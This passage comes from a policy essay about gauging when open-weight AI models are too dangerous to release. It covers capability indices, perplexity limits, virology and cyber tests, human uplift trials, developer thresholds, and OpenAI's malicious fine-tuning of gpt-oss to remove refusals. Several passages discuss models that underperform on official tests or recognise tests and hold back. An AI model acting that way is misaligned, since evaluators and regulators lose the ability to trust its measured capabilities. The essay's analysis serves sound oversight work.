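Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, with a difficulty of 130 for the easy one and 150 for the hard one. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Conversely, a model tested only on the easy benchmark that scores 73% and a model tested only on the hard one that scores 27% both have a capability of about 140. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks show how far apart the difficulties are. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores.

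The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The 20-point gap between the two models would then mean tasks about 16 times as long.

The index would be hard to use in a law because its scores are uncertain and can change. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154.0, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a regulator couldn't be confident about which side of a 153 limit the model was on. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates the whole index, so a model could cross the limit after release without being modified. A law could freeze one version of the index, but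 the benchmarks in that version would soon become too easy.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues, whose 2025 paper introduced the method, call this an oversimplification but find that it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, their formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The remaining errors have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and so did Google's Gemini models on one that involves images.

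### General ability and dangerous knowledge

The best-known evidence that general scores track danger comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), which examined whether apparent progress on safety benchmarks was really just progress in general ability. The paper compared many safety benchmarks with a general capability score, including WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for knowledge useful to weapon makers. It reversed the WMDP scores so that models with less of this knowledge scored higher. The reversed scores fell sharply as general capability rose, which means that more capable models answered more of the questions correctly.

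This is good evidence about knowledge in 2024 models but weaker evidence about harm. WMDP resembles multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. Choosing the right answer from four options is also very different from doing laboratory work.

Newer evaluations of cyberattack capabilities use more realistic tasks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits, or code that takes advantage of software flaws. The leading models' scores had risen roughly linearly since early 2025, as general scores had. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The general index has recently risen 16.6 points a year, so seven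 months of progress on it equals nearly 10 points.

General and dangerous ability can be strongly correlated across all models but much less so among models near a limit, which are the ones a regulator has to tell apart. Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.9. If the models near the limit vary only a quarter as much in general ability, and the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among them is about 0.46, and general ability accounts for only about a fifth of the differences in dangerous ability.

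### A specialist with an average score

A model can be average overall and still lead in one dangerous field. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), despite being very capable in their own area. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cybersecurity index.

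If a developer fine-tuned an open model with a general score of 140 until it wrote exploits as well as a model with a score of 160, its general score would hardly change. Even if one of the 41 benchmarks covered exploits and the index were a simple average, a 20-point improvement on that benchmark would raise the index by only about half a point. A limit of 150 would therefore allow the model's release, even though it writes exploits as well as a model the limit would block.

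A limit based on a general benchmark index would not apply to ESM3, a protein model that can't take most of the index's tests. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the software flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one, and an attacker would still have to write the exploit. But if the claim is right, even a model far down the general ranking could help with part of an attack.

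DeepSeek's December policy compares models within each risk area instead of ranking them overall. A regulator could likewise use separate tests for dangerous fields, and use a model's general score to decide whether to run them.

### How a fixed score expires

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A limit of 50% would have seemed remote at launch, but a model far exceeded it within 14 months.

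Saturation means that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good models from better ones. In the invented example, raising a model's capability from 130 to 140 raises its score on the easy benchmark from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 160 to 170 raises the score only from 95% to 98%. Saturation caused confusion about Mythos Preview, which looked no better than GPT-5.5 on some cybersecurity tests because both scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap between them.

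The highest achievable score on a benchmark isn't always 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can attack 898 real software flaws, but estimates that only 60 to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. On that estimate, no model could reach a limit of 75%, however dangerous it was.

Combined scales last longer because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. A score of 150 should mean about the same in 2028 as in 2026, but more models will exceed it. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the best open-weight reasoning models gain about 13.3 ECI points a year. At that rate, they would reach a limit set 10 points above the best open model in about nine months. After that, more and more releases would need a review, including many from developers with no special skill. Without updates, a score limit would gradually cover nearly every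 release, which is the opposite of the problem with a compute limit, which gradually stops covering dangerous models.

Past trends are also an unreliable guide to how long a limit will last. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A regulator who had relied on the earlier trend would have expected a new limit to last almost twice as long as it did.

### One model, several scores

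A model doesn't have one true benchmark score. Part of the problem is contamination, which happens when benchmark questions leak into the training data and the model can recall the answers. If a fraction f of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, its score is

observed score = f + (1 − f) × s,

where s is its score on questions it hasn't seen. A model that can solve 40% of new questions would score 52% if a fifth of the test had leaked, so a limit of 50% would wrongly restrict it. Secret questions reduce the problem, but testing a hosted model usually means sending them to the developer's servers. A regulator who receives the weights before release can run the test privately.

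The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a task in 10% of independent attempts has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9^16) of solving it at least once in 16 tries. OpenAI reports results for its simulated network attacks on that basis, while most other tests in Epoch AI's cybersecurity index allow one attempt. A rule that sets a percentage limit without specifying the number of attempts is therefore close to meaningless.

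A model's benchmark score depends partly on the prompts, tools and amount of reasoning used. Ho and colleagues note that the results they collected from other organisations often came from different scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Epoch AI uses each model's best score on each benchmark, while *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates a model separately at each level of reasoning effort. The best score is the safer choice for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can set the effort as high as they can afford.

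Developers can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, before releasing Llama 4. If the scores of 27 equally good models differ only through random error, the highest score will on average be too high by about two standard deviations of that error. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but that does not affect the statistical point.

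High scores attract customers and investors, but under a release limit a developer needs a low score to publish its model. These incentives partly offset each other, since a company that advertises a score of 155 will struggle to convince a regulator that its model deserves 145. But the company could advertise results from long reasoning and many attempts, then submit a single quick attempt to the regulator, or train the model to underperform on the official test. Safeguards against inflated scores, such as secret questions, do little to stop a developer from deliberately scoring low.

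### Perplexity as an alternative

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text and requires no exam questions. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

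For a text of N tokens, w_1 to w_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1))).

P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the last token 0.4, and the others the same probabilities as before, would have a perplexity of about 2.2. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that scaling laws predict. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit based on it would set the minimum perplexity a model could have.

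*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

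The evaluation group METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, so a fixed perplexity limit could also go out of date quickly.

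Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, resists some of the manipulation that affects benchmarks. A developer can't improve it with a clever prompt or longer reasoning. Regulators can test on text written after training ended, which rules out memorised answers and costs much less than hiring experts to write new questions. Because better training methods lower perplexity, a perplexity limit also accounts for rising efficiency, unlike a compute limit.

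A developer trying to stay within a limit, however, wants a high perplexity and can easily get one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick and could reverse it with a little training. Larsen and colleagues worry about subtler versions, and about honest changes in training methods that raise perplexity without making the model weaker.

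Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If another model splits the same four-token text into eight tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, its perplexity is 1.8 instead of 3.2. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

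*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a less accurate model can have the better (lower) perplexity score, even when scores are honestly reported. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 60%. Another answers 90% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. The second model is more accurate but has the higher perplexity, 2.0 against 1.8, because the formula heavily penalises its few confident mistakes.

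### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing the training setup or the test format, and a limit on loss would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

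The figures for OpenAI's models support the first objection. The last column shows scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. These scores aren't comparable with the ones Epoch AI publishes.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
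| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a considerably stronger model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov measured how much this matters for open-weight models, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula based on the base model's log-perplexity and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight scores. If that pattern held, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller because, as Kaplan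 expects, developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki, whose proposal is similar, also mentions other measurements and acknowledges that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults because they think companies could improve a common standard once they had one.

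### Perplexity and published weights

Pachocki's proposal is about how fast leading companies should develop AI, whether or not they publish the weights. A similar rule for open release might require a review of any model whose perplexity after pretraining is below some value. That value would have to be higher than one set for the leading companies. The best open models trail the leaders by some months, so a limit just beyond the leaders' models wouldn't affect open models.

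Perplexity is easier to check for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because anyone with the weights can see the probabilities, which hosting companies often withhold. But a regulator would need the base version, and some developers publish only the finished model. The base version also gives some idea of what outsiders could build by adding their own reinforcement learning.

A limit on the base model's perplexity would not capture the gains from distillation in the models DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, because that training came after pretraining. A limit based on mathematics or reasoning tests would reflect the improvement.

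## Tests for dangerous capabilities and what they say about harm

Dangerous-capability tests examine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, which mathematics scores and perplexity do not show directly. Some take an afternoon of computing and others take a summer of laboratory work. The slower tests generally measure something closer to real harm.

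### From written questions to trials with people

The cheapest tests are sets of questions. The best known in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. The full version has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. A model's score is the share it gets right. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

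A full run costs about $110 if a model writes 10,000 tokens per question, at the price of $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Paying experts to write new questions when the old ones leak or become too easy costs more.

In a simulated task, the model has to do something instead of answering a question. To test for cyberattack capabilities, testers build a practice network with planted weaknesses and give the model tools and a goal, such as reading a protected file. A program then checks whether the model succeeded. Building the network and sealing it off from the internet takes engineering work, but reusing it costs little more than the computing.

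Biology has no equally clear test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It includes two long virology tasks in which the model plans on paper how to acquire a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In another test, the model designs DNA fragments meant to get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might.

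A model's score is easier to interpret when compared with those of human specialists. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has given the same RNA problem to 57 specialists since 2018. Each had two to three hours to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would perform and to design better ones. Mythos 5.1's predictions beat those of the 90th-percentile specialist, and one of its eight attempts beat the best specialist's. The specialists worked for at most 171 hours in total, and Dyno can reuse their results as long as the problem stays secret.

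Specialists can also work through an attack scenario with the model and rate its help. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for help that adds nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time.

An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's own performance. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give only one group the model, and calculate

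uplift = success rate with the model / success rate without it.

A value of 1 means the model made no difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The trial's 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $450,000, before the cost of the laboratory, materials and staff.

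### What a virology score shows

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the VCT, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Much weaker models also do well. Meta's Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, roughly matched the experts on the VCT's text-only questions and a related test, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). A release threshold set at the experts' average would therefore cover models that were not built for biology.

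Whether a model reaches "expert level" also depends on the test. Before releasing its gpt-oss models with open weights, OpenAI tested them on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model in the comparison scored above the human average of 40%. OpenAI also took 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols and required short written answers instead. On those, every model scored below 42%, the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. A rule that restricted models at expert level would have restricted the gpt-oss models based on the first test but not the second.

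Small differences in scores mean even less, because a change in testing software can reverse them. On the VCT, Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% with the older software, but Mythos 5 won by 59% to 55% with an updated version.

To cause harm with a model that scores high on the VCT, a person still has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers, obtain the materials, carry out the procedure by hand and complete every other part of the project. The VCT tests none of this. A regulator can conclude from a high score that written knowledge is no longer the model's main limitation, but not that a beginner could use the model to make a virus. A low score would be more informative, because a model that can't find the fault in a written description of an experiment is unlikely to guide a beginner through a real one.

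### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested the next part of this chain. Most of their participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

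For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

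The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

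AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with it and 55.3% without. This difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), although it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The models may have had little effect on the full sequence because they helped most with a step that more than half the participants could do without AI, while few managed the later steps. If success rates at the other steps stay the same, the improvement in growing cells raises the completion rate for the whole sequence by only about a quarter.

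The participants' chat logs may explain why models that outscore virologists helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and beginners would have had trouble spotting the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. Four in ten people with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

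In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit that the main comparison was too small to detect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 350 people in each group, and about 100,000 hours of their work, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

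The conclusion a regulator can draw from the trial depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a rule treats a doubling of novices' success as dangerous. A developer who has to show that uplift is below 2 can't do so with the pooled estimate, because its interval extends to 2.62. A regulator who has to show some uplift before restricting these models can't do so either, because the interval extends down to 0.74. The trial makes a threefold uplift unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models on separate laboratory tasks. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the result doesn't apply to trained scientists or to the models of late 2026.

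### Ruling danger out and showing that it is present

A test that every dangerous model would pass can rule out danger when a model fails it. Such a test is usually much easier than the harmful act, so passing it is weak evidence of danger. Anthropic describes Dyno's RNA problem as necessary but insufficient in this sense. A test that only a dangerous model would pass can show that danger is present, but it usually has to be close to the real task. A model may fail such a test only because the testers didn't try hard enough.

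The first kind loses its value once harmless models pass too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and every dangerous model passes. If 20% of harmless models also pass, then passing raises the chance of danger to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%.

Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous and that all of these pass a dangerous-capability test, meaning they can do the tasks it sets. If 95% of harmless models also pass, the probability that a model is dangerous rises only to 10.5% when it passes, so the result gives the regulator almost no information. Failing would still rule out danger, but hardly any new model fails.

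The developer then needs the second kind of test, which is slow and often inconclusive. Someone might initially think AI is equally likely to triple the odds of success or have no effect. If a trial with as much statistical power as Hong and colleagues' then found no significant effect, that person should lower the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22%. This is useful evidence, but 22% is still far above the 1% limit in the earlier example about publishing weights.

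When tests are inconclusive, developers have assumed that the model may be dangerous. The 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 explains that Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave meaningful help with weapons. The following year, Anthropic moved away from thresholds that tests rule in or out and towards overall judgements of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. That model had scored at or near the maximum on many of the concrete tests.

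If a test is saturated, a company that hosts its model can take precautions with fairly little disruption, such as some false alarms from its filters. The equivalent precaution for open weights is usually to withhold them, so the same test result could stop an open developer from releasing the model at all.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-resourced team developing a novel chemical or biological weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise need.

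Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, even though the model had matched some of the best specialists on the RNA problem. The experts who worked with the model found that it rarely had new ideas, went along with poor plans until challenged, and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), published three weeks later, largely because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses.

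In November, Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but doubts the process behind it. In one exercise, teams used the model to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

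Mowshowitz expects a sudden advance when someone eventually finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Anthropic's findings give this worry some support. Better prompts and tools partly made up for the failures it observed in Mythos 5.1, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. If someone discovers a much better method after the weights are public, the test result that justified release will be out of date.

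### How developers word their thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers, nine of which set capability thresholds. The table shows how five of them described help with known weapons or similar threats in December 2025, along with Anthropic's current wording.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What the model has to do | Compared with |
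| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" them make or obtain and use a weapon | Not stated |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with basic relevant training | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | Groups with low to medium resources | Add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
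| Meta (first outcome) | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enable them to "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols | What the model "uniquely" enables |
| Microsoft (High) | People with medium skill, such as a science education | Give "meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known threat | Not stated |
| Magic | Non-experts | Enable them to make a viable pandemic agent | Not stated |

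The policies agree fairly well on which actors should worry a developer, but less on how much help from a model is too much. Applying them to the trial by Hong and colleagues gives different answers. The models would fall below Meta's threshold because only 5% of participants with AI completed the central tasks, which is too few to count as "consistent". OpenAI's comparison with 2021 tools roughly matches the trial's control group, but careful readers could disagree about whether a 1.4-fold improvement is "meaningful". Google DeepMind's wording would also require the evaluator to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do.

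Numerical limits would make the answers more consistent, and the policies of xAI and Magic rely on them more than most others do. Anyone applying a limit of 22.1% on the VCT would get the same answer, but it would still be weak evidence of harm. A better rule would specify the participants, their tasks, the control group's tools, the largest acceptable uplift and who bears the burden of proof. An outsider could then apply it without guessing what "meaningful" means, though the choice of acceptable uplift would remain a political judgement.

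The law currently leaves most decisions about thresholds to developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess theirs. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires risk levels to be measurable and to include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Developers can also reword their thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold previously referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the new version a clarification, but an outsider comparing models from before and after the change can't be sure that both were judged by the same standard.

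### Objections and replies

Realistic tests take a long time. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. An eight-week trial that began when Anthropic published its results for Mythos 5.1 would have ended less than two weeks before Mythos 5.2 appeared. For open models, though, a staged release like Z.AI's can leave time for a trial before the weights are published. Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier because it considers the trials unlikely to change its assessment. This saves time, but several small advances can add up to a large one that nobody has tested in a trial.

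Testers may also fail to draw out a model's best performance, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 more time and tokens for the RNA problem, along with eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, Mythos 5.1's results improved on every measure. The standard test had understated what it could do. The usual response is to treat a score as a minimum and set the threshold some way below the dangerous level. This margin is less reliable if a model can recognise a test and hold back. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, but thought this wasn't yet distorting the results much, and Mowshowitz agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

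Developers' results also have a credibility problem, because developers run most of the tests on their own models and profit from releasing them. Expert ratings leave them considerable room for judgement. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. Outside involvement can reduce the conflict of interest. Dyno graded the RNA results itself, and Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance and had an independent statistician assign the groups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of their funders but had no authority over the design. Anyone can repeat the automated tests after an open-weight release, which is too late to stop the release but should discourage false reporting.

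The tests can still miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Most developers test for weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but fewer test for mass persuasion or a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. Even within biology, a trial with beginners can't show how much a model helps professionals. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. Defenders of testing reply that experts can explore a model without a fixed list of questions, and that a high general score can prompt them to look further. Neither method is guaranteed to find an unfamiliar danger.

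### Why the final decision still rests on these tests

Compute, size and general scores can support a release decision only if one assumes how much more dangerous models become as they grow more capable. Dangerous-capability tests examine part of that assumption. Hong and colleagues showed that the assumption can be far off. A regulator looking only at virology scores would have expected mid-2025 models to help beginners much more than they did.

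Heim and Koessler rank direct estimates of risk above capability tests, but anyone estimating risk would need the same tests to learn much of what the model can do.

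## Testing the weights in the form outsiders will have them

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss. One of the biology tests consists of requests for written help with the stages of creating a biological threat. With its safety training intact, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and gave the model extra practice in biology, it scored above the human experts' baseline. The zero is almost useless for deciding whether to publish the weights, because outsiders who have them can also train the refusals away. It would have been useful evidence if OpenAI had only hosted the model, since users would have had to get past the refusals.

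Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of text models fine-tuned to stop refusing requests are already online. People who run a model themselves can also leave out the developer's filters, train the model in a new skill, or connect it to a search engine and other software.

When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version for everyone. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by early 2026.

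A test for open release has to estimate what a capable outsider could turn the weights into. This is harder than testing the model with its filters switched off, which DeepSeek's December policy requires.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible, a process Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train the released model much further but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

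They used reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to 0% without making it less capable. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the area where it was furthest behind experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

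They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology they also compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four biology tests chosen by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on the others | Clearly better on one, about equal or slightly better on the others |
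| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The extra training helped a lot in biology, partly because it ended the refusals. It hardly helped in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had never refused. Most failures there came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and the model had already been trained extensively to overcome those. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, and none added more than four percentage points.

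Repeated attempts would help an attacker more, but the gains would come slowly. By extrapolation, the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would risk discovery.

OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The results support the arguments that even the worst-case version was weaker overall than a model below the High threshold, and that it added only a little to what open models could already do.

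### What the test left out

The first of those arguments depends on OpenAI's own judgement of o3. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, which it had released a few weeks earlier, as High in biology, so a somewhat stronger open model could have failed the same comparison.

The "worst case" is the worst that one team managed in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that the cybersecurity data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also filtered documents on hazardous biology out of the original training data, and the team didn't test what would happen if an attacker put them back.

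OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training, which would have been expensive. This makes the rivals look weaker than they could be and exaggerates what gpt-oss adds, which errs on the side of caution. The conflict of interest is a more serious problem, because OpenAI trained the model, chose most of the tests and decided whether to publish it, although SecureBio helped with part of the evaluation.

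*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends testing performance after adversarial fine-tuning before any model's release. Developers have also relied on other evidence. Meta justified publishing its Code World Model on the grounds that it scored no higher than similar open models in biology and chemistry, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release. Outside testers could do for smaller developers the testing that OpenAI did itself, but they would need early access to the weights and a large computing budget.

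### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

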